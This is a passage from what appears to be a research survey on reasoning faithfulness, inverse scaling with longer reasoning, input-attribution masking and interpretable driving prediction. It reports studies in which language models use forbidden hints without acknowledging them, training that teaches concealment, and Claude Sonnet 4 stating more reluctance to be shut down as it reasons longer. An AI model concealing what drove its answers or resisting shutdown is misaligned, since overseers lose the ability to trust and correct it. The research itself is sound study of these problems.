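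To test whether the solution influenced the model's answer, the researchers replace the solution with one from an unrelated problem and run the model again. If the answer changes, the original solution probably did influence it. A reward model can't make this comparison, because it receives only the prompt and the response.

To test how a reward model scores answers with this limited information, the team had a larger language model write three answers to each of 200 problems: a wrong one, a correct one that acknowledged using the solution, and a correct one that didn't. Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, scored both kinds of correct answer above the wrong one, but scored those that acknowledged using the solution lower than those that didn't. Without the instruction, it scored both highly. The reward model penalises a model for admitting that it broke the instructions, which is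 reasonable, but gives full reward to one that breaks them without saying so.

The other experiment asks the model to fill a gap with a male or female pronoun, as in "The client called the toolmaker after hearing a good review of ___ service." The profession is the hint, and the prompt tells the model not to rely on stereotypes about it. For comparison, the researchers replace the profession with a neutral word such as "person".

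Even before further training, Llama 3.1 8B used the forbidden solutions. It answered 74.8% of the maths problems correctly when the prompt included the right solution and 56.7% when it didn't, but mentioned the solution in only 1.6% of its responses.

The researchers next sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. On the maths problems, this raised accuracy with the solution from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that mentioned the solution from 2.7% to 1.7%. Accuracy without the solution also rose, from 56.4% to 78.6%, and the advantage from having the solution shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0. Much of the improvement therefore came from the reward model picking out correct answers rather than from more hidden copying.

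The pronoun results are stronger evidence. Choosing the highest-scoring response raised the rate of stereotypical answers from 56.7% to 72.4% when the sentence named a profession, but only from 49.1% to 51.5% when it didn't. The effect of the profession nearly tripled, from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while acknowledgements of a stereotype rose by only 7 points. (The language model that counted acknowledgements agreed with the researchers on 79% of the pronoun responses they checked, compared with 95% for maths.)

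### Warning the reward model

Ferreira and colleagues address the problem by giving the reward model the result of the comparison, which they call a causal attribution. If removing the hint changes the answer, software adds a sentence to the response acknowledging that the model used the hint. The reward model already penalises such acknowledgements, so it gives the response a lower score without being retrained.

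They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The simple rule adds it whenever the two answers differ. The strict rule adds it only if the answer with the hint is correct (or stereotypical) and the answer without it is not. With the best of 16 responses, the strict rule removed 41% of the advantage from the maths solutions and 71% of the effect of the professions, compared with 9% and 32% for the simple rule. Adding the sentence to every response did little, so the benefit came from choosing which responses to add it to.

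They also used the scores to train the language model by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model's weights to make a preferred response more probable relative to a rejected one. For each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses were the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten. The table shows the percentage of explanations that were unfaithful, meaning the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the hint was present and didn't acknowledge the hint. "Single" is one response in which the model picks the most probable token at each step, and "majority" is the most common result among 16 samples.

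| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Maths, single | Maths, majority | Pronouns, single | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| 8B reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| 8B reward model, simple rule | 24.5 | 33.6 | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| 8B reward model, strict rule | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| 27B reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| 27B reward model, simple rule | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
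| 27B reward model, strict rule | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training with the 27B reward model made explanations less faithful on every measure, but training with the 8B one made the pronoun explanations slightly more faithful. The remedy worked well for pronouns, but for maths the strict rule lowered the figures by only 1.4 to 3.6 points, and the model was still less faithful than before training by the majority measure. Llama 3.2 3B gave broadly similar results.

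The added sentence penalises any use of the hint, even when the response acknowledges it. The training therefore mainly teaches the model to avoid the hint rather than to disclose using it. That is suitable when the hint is a solution the model is forbidden to use, but it would be less useful for a doctor who wants to know which of several legitimate facts led to a diagnosis.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward openness directly. In their method, a second language model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. The first model earns a reward when the prediction is right, whether or not it used the hint. They measured the result with

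$$G = \sqrt{\text{TPR} \times (1-\text{FPR})}$$

where TPR is the share of hint-driven answers that the second model detects and FPR is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. Flagging everything scores zero. Training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. But the improvement didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer, and for more general changes to the question, predictions improved by only 2 points.

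### Finding the inputs an answer depends on

Ferreira and colleagues' method only works if the developer already knows which part of the prompt to remove. Five years earlier, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (De Cao, Schlichtkrull, Aziz and Titov, 2020) had introduced differentiable masking, a method for finding the important parts of an input automatically. Three of the four authors, including Titov, listed affiliations with both Amsterdam and Edinburgh.

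It can be badly misleading to explain a model's answer by deleting as many input words as possible without changing the answer, then treating the remaining words as the cause. Suppose a model has to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to produce the answer "yes", so the method deletes everything else, even though the model had to count all the 8s and 1s in the original list. The researchers use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of concluding that a model ignored a word because the word turned out to be unnecessary.

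Differentiable masking instead trains a small classifier to predict from the model's own activations which words it can do without. The classifier gives each word *i* a value *z*ᵢ, where 1 means keep and 0 means remove. The method then replaces the removed words with a learned neutral vector *b* and runs the model again on the altered input:

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$$

Training removes as many words as it can while keeping the model's output nearly the same:

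$$\min_{\phi,\,b} \sum_{x} \lVert z \rVert_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(x),\,f(\hat{x})\big] \le m$$

Here φ is the classifier's weights, the first expression counts the words the classifier keeps, *f* is the model under study, *D* measures the difference between the model's two outputs, and *m* is the largest difference allowed. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient to train on, so during training the method draws *z* from a distribution that allows values in between but often gives exactly 0.

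The classifier receives activations only up to a chosen layer and must use the same rule for all examples, so it can't search for a lucky combination of words in one sentence. When the team instead fitted a separate mask to each example, the results again resembled those from simple deletion.

On the digit task, where the researchers could work out the right answer, differentiable masking matched it almost perfectly and four other methods did not. They then applied it to BERT, an early language model, which was given a passage about where two American football teams practised and stayed before the Super Bowl and asked where the Broncos practised. Simple deletion kept little except the answer, "Stanford University". Differentiable masking showed that BERT also used the question, the word "practice" and the other place names, and that it took 13 to 16 of its 24 layers to rule out the Broncos'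 hotel.

De Cao and colleagues chose not to judge the method by whether people agreed with its explanations, because agreement would measure only how plausible the explanations were. But nobody knows the true explanation for real tasks, so the best evidence comes from the digit task. The method also requires access to the model's activations, and the team tested it on short answers rather than long written reasoning.

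### The dispute over written reasoning

Longer reasoning sometimes makes answers less accurate, and researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning reveals why it gave its answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that it often doesn't. They consider an explanation faithful if its steps affect the answer, the answer depends on those steps, the steps include every important cause, and the logic is sound. They waver on the last condition with good reason, since an accurate account of illogical reasoning would itself be illogical.

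Barez and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the correct option always appeared in the same position in the worked examples. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by up to 36%, but they never mentioned this pattern in their explanations. They also cite an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations, which showed that the model added 36 and 59 partly by retrieving memorised patterns. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model computes along many routes at once, while text can describe only one at a time.

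They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and 21.7% built a method or safety argument on the assumption that written reasoning shows how the model works. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems, including cars that explain their driving.

Much of the evidence comes from planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, found rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve open models. These percentages are approximate, since three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead of planting hints, as when a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite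 answers and justifies each differently.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, because any short account omits something. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many cases this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one case 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers. In another test, they changed models' weights to remove single reasoning steps from memory. For one small Llama model, at least half of the explanations tested contained a step that mattered. They also found that part of a hint's effect can pass through the written reasoning even when it never mentions the hint.

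These results and the hint tests measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. If a model invents a calculation that leads to the hinted answer, deleting the calculation may well change the answer, but a reader still can't learn from the calculation that the hint was the reason. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls the missing hint a failure of completeness and treats necessity (whether the answer depends on the reasoning) as a separate property. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates necessity from whether the reasoning constrains the answer, which it tests by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the model follows them.

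Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* mentions the hint:

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Here *n* is the number of sampled responses that switched to the hinted answer, and *c* is the number of those that mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 responses, which the researchers interpret as incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. But a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would reach about the same figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89. Someone who reads a single response would usually not learn about the hint. For hints in the prompt's formatting or metadata, sampling more responses hardly helped.

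Both sides accept that reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to work something out. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some hints stated a wrong answer, while others required a calculation to find it. All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 followed them without saying so at a rate 38 percentage points higher than it chose the same answers with no hint. With the harder hints, unacknowledged use fell close to the no-hint rate for most models, although a model may have ignored a hard hint because it couldn't solve it.

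Dhoot and colleagues also compared four stages in the training of OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After training on example responses, the model followed simple hints most often but was most open about them. Direct preference optimisation then made it follow fewer hints but conceal more of those it did follow, often by deriving the hinted answer and presenting the derivation as its own. Later reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers didn't restore the openness. This agrees with Ferreira and colleagues' finding on a newer model, but the comparison covers one model family and 100 questions.

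## Tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse

Models write out their reasoning mainly because it makes their answers more accurate, whether or not the reasoning reveals how they reached them. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes the answers worse. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question, not the computation used to train it. Inverse scaling means that increasing something that normally helps, such as reasoning length or model size, lowers accuracy.

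Aryo Gema, who also led the work on DeCoRe, was an Edinburgh doctoral student and did this research on a fellowship with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The University of Edinburgh's *Why more thinking isn’t always better* (2025) names Beatrice Alex as Gema's supervisor and Pasquale Minervini as co-supervisor. Of the research paper's fourteen authors, only these three are from Edinburgh. Gema developed the tasks, ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the paper. Alex and Minervini gave feedback and helped with the writing, and Ethan Perez of Anthropic oversaw the project.

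### How the team varied the length

The team tested nine models: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o-series, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. They varied the length of the models' reasoning in two ways.

In the first setup, the team gave the model a token budget in the prompt, such as 1,024 or 16,384, along with a keyword such as "think harder" or "ultrathink", and told it to use the whole budget. For the OpenAI models, the team used the built-in low, medium and high settings instead. Models didn't follow their budgets closely, but on average they wrote more when given larger ones. The team then compared accuracy across budgets.

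In the second setup, the prompt didn't mention a budget. The team sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks. Each rank includes one response to every question, so the ranks with longer responses don't contain more hard questions. But the model determines the length of each response, and getting stuck may cause it both to write more and to answer wrongly.

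### Counting, predicting and solving puzzles

The counting questions are trivial but contain irrelevant details. In one, Gema and colleagues tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, then add a friend's riddle giving a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. They then ask how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Other versions use snippets of Python code instead of probabilities.

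| Irrelevant details | Model | Who set the length | Accuracy, short or no reasoning | Accuracy, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers | Nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4 | Researchers | Nearly 100% | About 80% |
| Mathematical | OpenAI o3 | Researchers | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Mathematical, five per question | DeepSeek R1 | Model | 70% | 30% |

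In one example, Opus 4 had to count the games when given a board game and a video game. The prompt also included a 13% chance that they were imported, an upper limit of 38 games and a hint that the total was even. Without reasoning, the model answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but went back to the percentage each time, and finally answered 26 because 13 times 2 is even and below 38.

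The o-series models mostly ignored the mathematical details. With Python code, their accuracy rose as they reasoned longer but stayed below Opus 4's, even after Opus 4's declined. They had more trouble with questions that resembled a famous problem. One such question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 did better when the team added more irrelevant details, apparently because these made the birthday paradox harder to recognise, so o3 answered the actual question.

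In the prediction task, models estimated students' grades, from 0 to 10, from facts about their lifestyles. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and exercised for nine, and had a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a small reasoning budget and 5 with the largest, after inferring that the student must be exhausted. Study hours are the best predictor of grades in these data (a correlation of 0.73), but as the budget grew, Opus 4's predictions depended less on them and more on sleep and stress. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also got worse with larger budgets, while Qwen3-32B improved.

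The effect disappeared for every model except o3-mini when the models saw examples of other students and their grades. The examples have to be representative, though. When the team drew them from a group in which study hours and grades were related differently, the typical error rose from about 0.2 points to more than 1.2, and longer reasoning didn't reduce it.

The logic puzzles come from an existing benchmark. In one, eight people stand in a row, each with a different hobby, sport, favourite flower, football team and so on, and the model has to use dozens of clues to work out where the Tennessee Titans supporter stands. One response used 6,205 tokens and correctly put the supporter in position 8, while another used 21,774 and chose position 5. In shorter responses, the models tended to work through the clues in order, while in longer ones they tried many arrangements and kept revisiting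 earlier deductions. When the models set the length themselves, all nine were less accurate in their longer responses.

### Questions about being switched off

The team also used 15 sets of questions about behaviour that might make an advanced AI system dangerous, such as seeking power or resisting correction. Most results were flat or noisy, but a set of 953 questions about survival drew attention as an exception. In one of these questions, the model is told that its developers have built a better assistant and will unplug it, and is asked whether it is okay with that.

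As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and stayed at about 71–72% for DeepSeek R1. Sonnet 4 was the only model with a consistent decline on these questions. It tended to discuss shutdown in practical terms when its reasoning budget was small, such as whether a replacement would serve users better. With a large budget, it used more emotional language and mentioned "a subtle reluctance about potential termination", but it often added that this preference might be simulated.

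These results show that Sonnet 4's stated answer depends on how long it reasons. They don't show that it wants to survive, because a model trained on human writing can write that it does without wanting anything. They also don't show that it would resist being switched off, since it only chose between two written answers and couldn't act. The instruction to use every token may also have pushed it to look for another view after reaching its first. In one response, it chose to accept being unplugged, then continued "upon deeper reflection" and changed its answer.

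The answers are also unstable in other ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency:

$$\text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts at the same question. Incoherence is 0 for a model that makes the same mistake every time and 1 for a model whose errors are all inconsistent. On the tasks measured, incoherence rose with reasoning length, and Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently in nearly every sample. If longer reasoning only made its choices more random, acceptance would move towards 50%, so randomness could account for much of the fall from 60% to 47%.

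Irrelevant text can change the answers even more. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated chat before questions from the same survival set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84.4% to 53.7%. With an unrelated document, gpt-oss-120b's score fell from 84.7% to 49.5%. A developer who wants to know what a model will say about shutdown therefore has to test it with both short and long reasoning, and with both clean and cluttered prompts. Gema and colleagues recommend testing across the full range of reasoning lengths. The developer also needs a test in which the model can act to find out what it would do.

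### Larger models and swapped names in Python

Two years earlier, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) had found inverse scaling with model size. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, they tested whether language models notice when a program gives familiar functions new names. Three of the four authors, including Shay Cohen, were in Edinburgh's School of Informatics, and the fourth, Ioannis Konstas, was at Heriot-Watt University, also in Edinburgh.

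In Python, `len` returns an object's length and `print` displays the object. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps the two names, so displaying the length of `x` now requires `len(print(x))`. The team took 1,000 functions from public code and put a swap like this before each. They then calculated whether a model assigned a higher probability to the original function, which was now wrong, or to a version with the names corrected.

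Every model preferred the wrong version every time, so a model could only do worse by being more confident in it. In two families of general text models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's GPT-3, the larger models were more confident. Size made little difference to the CodeGen models, which were built for programming. OpenAI's larger Codex model did better than the smaller one, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

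The team also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the models relied on which words usually occur together. McKenna's team found a similar preference for common phrases in inference tasks.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause this kind of mistake and may correct it. Gema and colleagues tested three models on nine tasks where larger models had done worse than smaller ones. One task redefines symbols, for example by setting π to 462, much as the Edinburgh test redefines names. With longer reasoning, Sonnet 4 became more accurate on this task, and the two OpenAI models stayed about the same. Longer reasoning also helped or made little difference on most of the other tasks.

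### Does the length cause the errors?

Gema and colleagues accept that most of their tasks, such as counting an apple and an orange, are artificial. They argue that simple tasks isolate the fault, and that real prompts also contain irrelevant material, for instance when a search returns loosely related documents. They think their tests may underestimate the problem in more complex situations.

Their own results limit this finding, however. Distracting philosophical remarks and facts about cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Longer reasoning also did not lower accuracy on four standard sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which includes irrelevant details. But the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens on those problems, so this was hardly a test of long reasoning.

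A more serious objection is that longer reasoning may not cause the errors. On the logic puzzles, four of the nine models improved when the researchers gave them larger budgets, and the other five showed no clear trend. With no set budget, however, all nine did worse in their longer responses. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B showed the same pattern on the counting questions with mathematical details. Gema and colleagues suggest that models manage their reasoning badly when nobody sets a budget. A simpler explanation is that confusion leads a model both to write more and to make errors.

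The Claude models' counting errors are better evidence, because accuracy fell even when the researchers set the reasoning length. Telling the models to use every token might have implied a trick question, so the team ran a third version that said they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still got worse on questions with mathematical details. On questions with Python code, Opus 4's decline was smaller, so the wording probably explains part of the effect.

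Lee and colleagues repeated the ranking method on more realistic tasks. Without distractions, longer responses were less accurate on some benchmarks and more accurate on others. When the prompt contained a long text written to resemble the question without changing its answer, longer responses were less accurate on every benchmark with every model they tested this way. This result makes the tasks look less contrived, but the ranking method can't rule out confusion as the cause.

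Another approach is to interrupt a model partway through its reasoning and ask for an answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) found that the final accuracy of six open models was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak during reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that more computation raised accuracy, but by less than stopping at the first correct answer would have. Stopping there requires already knowing the answer, so that comparison exaggerates what a better stopping rule could achieve.

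Longer reasoning has a different drawback when a model lacks a fact. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning led models to try to answer more questions, and so to hallucinate more. In one example, gpt-oss-20b began by expressing uncertainty and became more confident as it wrote, though it still lacked the information.

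### Models of 2026

Many newer models do much better with longer reasoning. On the interactive visual puzzles in *TuringSpace* (2026), raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased Claude Sonnet 5.5's success rate from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at around 30%. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgement, the Claude 5.5 models improved sharply with more reasoning, but the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

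In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 also improved on logic questions, by 20.6 points when it went from no reasoning to a little. It was still unreliable at the high reasoning setting, where it answered 94% of the original questions with the longest chains correctly but only 65% of equivalent versions.

Some models still get worse with longer reasoning. *CaveBench* (2026) asks about physical mechanisms shown in images. A higher reasoning setting lowered a Gemini model's accuracy from 15.5% to 8.0% but raised that of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%. Sol's accuracy also fell from 70% to 50% on one apparatus, but that is a difference of only two questions. On the visual tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), more reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost, and didn't improve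 Claude Fable 5's at all. The models failed to extract the right details from the image, and more reasoning didn't fix that.

Inverse scaling therefore persists on some tasks. The Claude family's accuracy on the counting questions fell with larger reasoning budgets in 2025, but the family now includes models that benefit greatly from longer reasoning on other tasks. The strongest models may also be better at deciding when to reason. In *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many tokens on the hardest quarter of the tasks as on the easiest quarter. A model that reasons briefly about easy questions has less opportunity to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, but these benchmarks test other skills and don't establish whether the newest models would still be distracted on the counting questions.

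## Predicting where other drivers are going

A self-driving car may have only a second to work out whether the vehicle ahead is about to turn. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) presents IGP2, a system that predicts how other vehicles will move by first inferring where their drivers want to go. All seven authors worked at Five AI, a British self-driving company, and five of them, including Stefano Albrecht and Ram Ramamoorthy, were also at Edinburgh's School of Informatics.

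Many earlier systems recognised only a vehicle's current manoeuvre, such as a lane change, so they didn't predict much beyond the end of it. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic gave promising results, but engineers struggled to find out why a network made a particular prediction. A driver's goal is more useful to a planner than the current manoeuvre, because it limits what the driver is likely to do next. In a plain-language account of the system, Brewitt (2020) gives the example of a car waiting to turn left at a junction. Another vehicle, which has right of way, has stopped to let an oncoming vehicle pass. The stopped driver probably wants to turn across the oncoming traffic and will have to wait, so the car at the junction has time to pull out.

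### How IGP2 infers a goal

IGP2 describes all driving with a few manoeuvres: following a lane, changing lane, turning, giving way and stopping. Each has conditions for starting and ending. For instance, changing lanes to the left requires a lane on the left that runs in the same direction, and the manoeuvre ends when the vehicle is in that lane and lined up with it. Each manoeuvre also specifies a path and target speeds.

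Macro actions join manoeuvres into common sequences, with the details filled in from the road layout. For example, "Exit right" means following the lane to the junction, giving way to the relevant traffic and turning right. Planning with macro actions is quicker than planning each movement of the steering wheel, because a few macro actions are enough to cross a junction.

The system lists possible goals for each nearby vehicle, such as the visible ends of the connecting roads. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is:

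$$p(G \mid s_{1:t}) \propto L(s_{1:t} \mid G)\, p(G)$$

Here *G* is a goal, *s*₁:ₜ is the vehicle's driving up to time *t*, and *p*(*G*) is the probability of the goal before any evidence. *L* is the likelihood, which measures how well the driving fits the goal:

$$L(s_{1:t} \mid G) = \exp\big(\beta(\bar{r} - \hat{r})\big)$$

To get the two rewards in this formula, IGP2 plans two routes to the goal. The first, with reward r̂ (r-hat), is the best route from the vehicle's position when the car first observed it. The second, with reward r̄ (r-bar), follows what the driver has done so far and then takes the best route from there. The rewards depend on driving time, smoothness, how sharply the path curves and the distance to the vehicle in front. If the driver has driven much as someone heading for that goal would, the two rewards are almost equal and *L* is close to 1. If the driving so far is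 a poor way to reach the goal, r̄ is lower and *L* falls towards zero. Researchers call this rational inverse planning because it works out the goal from the actions, the reverse of ordinary planning.

Suppose a vehicle stops at a junction where it could turn right or go straight on, and the two goals are equally probable beforehand. Its driving so far falls short of the best route by 0.1 if it is turning right and by 2 if it is going straight on, since stopping makes little sense for the second goal. With β at 1, the value the team used, the likelihoods are e^−0.1 (about 0.905) and e^−2 (about 0.135). Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.87 for turning right and 0.13 for going straight on.

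The number β sets how efficient drivers are assumed to be. With β at 2, the same shortfalls would give 0.98 and 0.02. With β at 0, the way a vehicle moved would not affect the result.

### Planning with uncertain predictions

IGP2 chooses the car's own moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and keeps a running score for each move. In the experiments, it ran 30 simulations every second. At the start of each one, it draws a current manoeuvre, a goal and a route for every other vehicle, according to their probabilities. In the example above, the vehicle would turn right in about 26 of the 30 simulations and go straight on in about four.

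In each simulation, the car tries up to five macro actions in a row. A collision scores −1, and reaching the car's own goal earns a reward calculated the same way as the other drivers' rewards. The search passes the score back to the macro actions that led to it. It then tries the promising ones more often but still sometimes tries the others. After the last simulation, the car carries out the macro action with the best score.

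Drawing goals at random keeps unlikely dangers in the calculation. If pulling out leads to a crash in the four simulations where the other vehicle goes straight on, the search counts those crashes even though a right turn is much more likely.

### Driving times in simulation

The team built four simulated situations and ran each 100 times with different starting positions and speeds. In one, a vehicle on the same road changes lane before an exit. Another is much like Brewitt's junction. In a third, a vehicle on a roundabout moves to the outside lane and slows down, which suggests it is about to leave. In the fourth, the car has to merge into a queue at a traffic light, and a vehicle joining the queue stops and leaves a gap.

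The table gives average driving times in seconds. "Most likely goal" is a version of IGP2 that plans only for the most probable goal and route of each vehicle. The two "speed" methods assume, without inferring goals, that each vehicle will finish its manoeuvre and then stay in its lane, either at its current speed or at its average speed over the last two seconds. The cautious method waits until all oncoming traffic with priority has passed.

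| Method | Lane change | Junction | Roundabout | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGP2 | 5.97 | 7.24 | 8.54 | 10.83 |
| Most likely goal | 5.99 | 7.23 | 8.36 | 10.40 |
| Current speed | 6.04 | 9.80 | 10.49 | 12.83 |
| Average speed | 6.01 | 11.31 | 10.49 | 13.59 |
| Cautious | 6.01 | 12.89 | 10.90 | 16.78 |

Inferring goals made almost no difference in the lane change, where every method eventually overtook. It saved the most time at the junction, where IGP2 took 44% less time than the cautious method and 26% less than the better of the two speed methods.

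Planning only for the most likely goal was slightly faster still on the roundabout and in the queue, but less safe. The team changed those two situations so that the other vehicle slowed down as if to leave or stop, then suddenly accelerated straight on. The most-likely-goal version had collisions in 2–3% of these runs, and the full system had none. In every collision, the other vehicle ran into the self-driving car.

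In two simulated towns with random traffic, both IGP2 and the cautious method completed all 20 routes, and IGP2 was considerably faster. A planner that considered only one macro action at a time didn't complete any, often because it took a wrong turn.

IGP2's decision at the junction has a simple explanation. The other vehicle slowed down and waited, which would be irrational if its driver wanted to turn left or go straight on. The driver therefore probably wants to turn right and will wait for the oncoming vehicle, so the self-driving car can pull out. The planner used the probability of a right turn, so the explanation is faithful to that extent. But the researchers worded it themselves and didn't test whether passengers found it useful. The University of Edinburgh's *Asking your self driving car to explain its decisions* describes a later project that lets people ask the car about its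 decisions in ordinary language.

### Inferring what is out of sight

When a vehicle in the queue stops and leaves a gap, IGP2 adds "stopping here" to its list of the driver's possible goals and infers that the driver is letting the self-driving car in. This could be a dangerous mistake, because the driver may instead be waiting to turn right while a vehicle that the self-driving car can't see comes the other way.

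Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, deal with this case. All eight worked at Five AI, and five were also at Edinburgh. Their method, GOFI, infers the driver's goal *g* together with the hidden objects *z*:

$$\Pr(g, z \mid s_{1:t}) \propto L(s_{1:t} \mid g, z)\, p(g)\, p(z)$$

The system has to jointly infer where a driver is going and whether another vehicle is coming, because each affects the evidence for the other. For example, stopping is evidence against a right turn only if the road is clear.

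Suppose the driver is equally likely to turn right or go straight on, and the probability of a hidden oncoming vehicle is 0.1. Stopping fits a right turn perfectly if the hidden vehicle exists, and the shortfall is 3 in the other three combinations. With β at 1, observing the stop raises the probability of a hidden vehicle from 0.10 to 0.54 and the probability of a right turn from 0.50 to 0.74. If a method ignored hidden vehicles, the stop would fit both goals equally badly and provide no information. GOFI uses the other driver's behaviour to infer what may be in places the car can't see.

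The team tested GOFI in four simulated scenarios. The hidden object was a pedestrian behind the other vehicle, a stopped vehicle further along the lane, an oncoming vehicle behind a building, or a stopped car around a corner. They gave each a prior probability of 0.1, since assuming that every blind spot contained a vehicle would make the car drive too cautiously. In the main tests, the car could never see the hidden object directly. GOFI completed more runs without a collision than either a method that inferred only goals or a version of GOFI that planned only for the most likely case.

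In three of the scenarios, the team also let the car see the object once it was no longer hidden. GOFI then avoided every collision. The other two methods also improved but still had some collisions because they sometimes reacted too late.

When the team removed the hidden object from two scenarios and changed the driver's goal, GOFI was less accurate than the method that inferred only goals, because it still considered hidden objects. Its estimated probability of a hidden object went back to about 0.1. It stayed above zero because normal driving doesn't rule out an object in the blind spot.

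GOFI also needs far more computation. It plans two routes for every combination of goal and hidden objects, and the number of combinations doubles with each hiding place. With three possible goals and four hiding places, it would plan 96 routes. The experiments used only one hidden object and one visible vehicle with two possible goals. The team also chose situations in which the hidden object mattered, so the results don't show how much GOFI would help in ordinary traffic.

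### Decision trees that a solver can check

Inverse planning is slow, and so complex that proving anything about its predictions is impractical. *GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with decision trees learned from recorded traffic. It still uses Bayes' rule, but gets the likelihood of each goal from a tree. The researchers were all at Edinburgh, and one of them, Albrecht, was also at Five AI.

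The tree tests such things as the vehicle's speed, whether it is in the correct lane for the goal, and how far away oncoming traffic is. The likelihood starts at 0.5, and each result multiplies it by a weight. At one T-junction, being in the correct lane for going straight on multiplies the likelihood for that goal by 1.97. If the vehicle also points more than 0.05 radians (about three degrees) to the left, it seems to be turning left, so the likelihood is multiplied by 0.30, leaving about 0.29.

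The team limited GRIT's trees to a depth of seven, so a person can explain any prediction by following at most seven tests. A whole tree of that depth can still contain up to 127 tests, more than Quinlan's unreadable chess tree.

GRIT's data came from drone footage of real traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. A neural network was the most accurate method overall. GRIT was about as accurate at two of the junctions and slightly less accurate at the third and at the roundabout. IGP2 did worse than both and was the only method too slow to run in real time.

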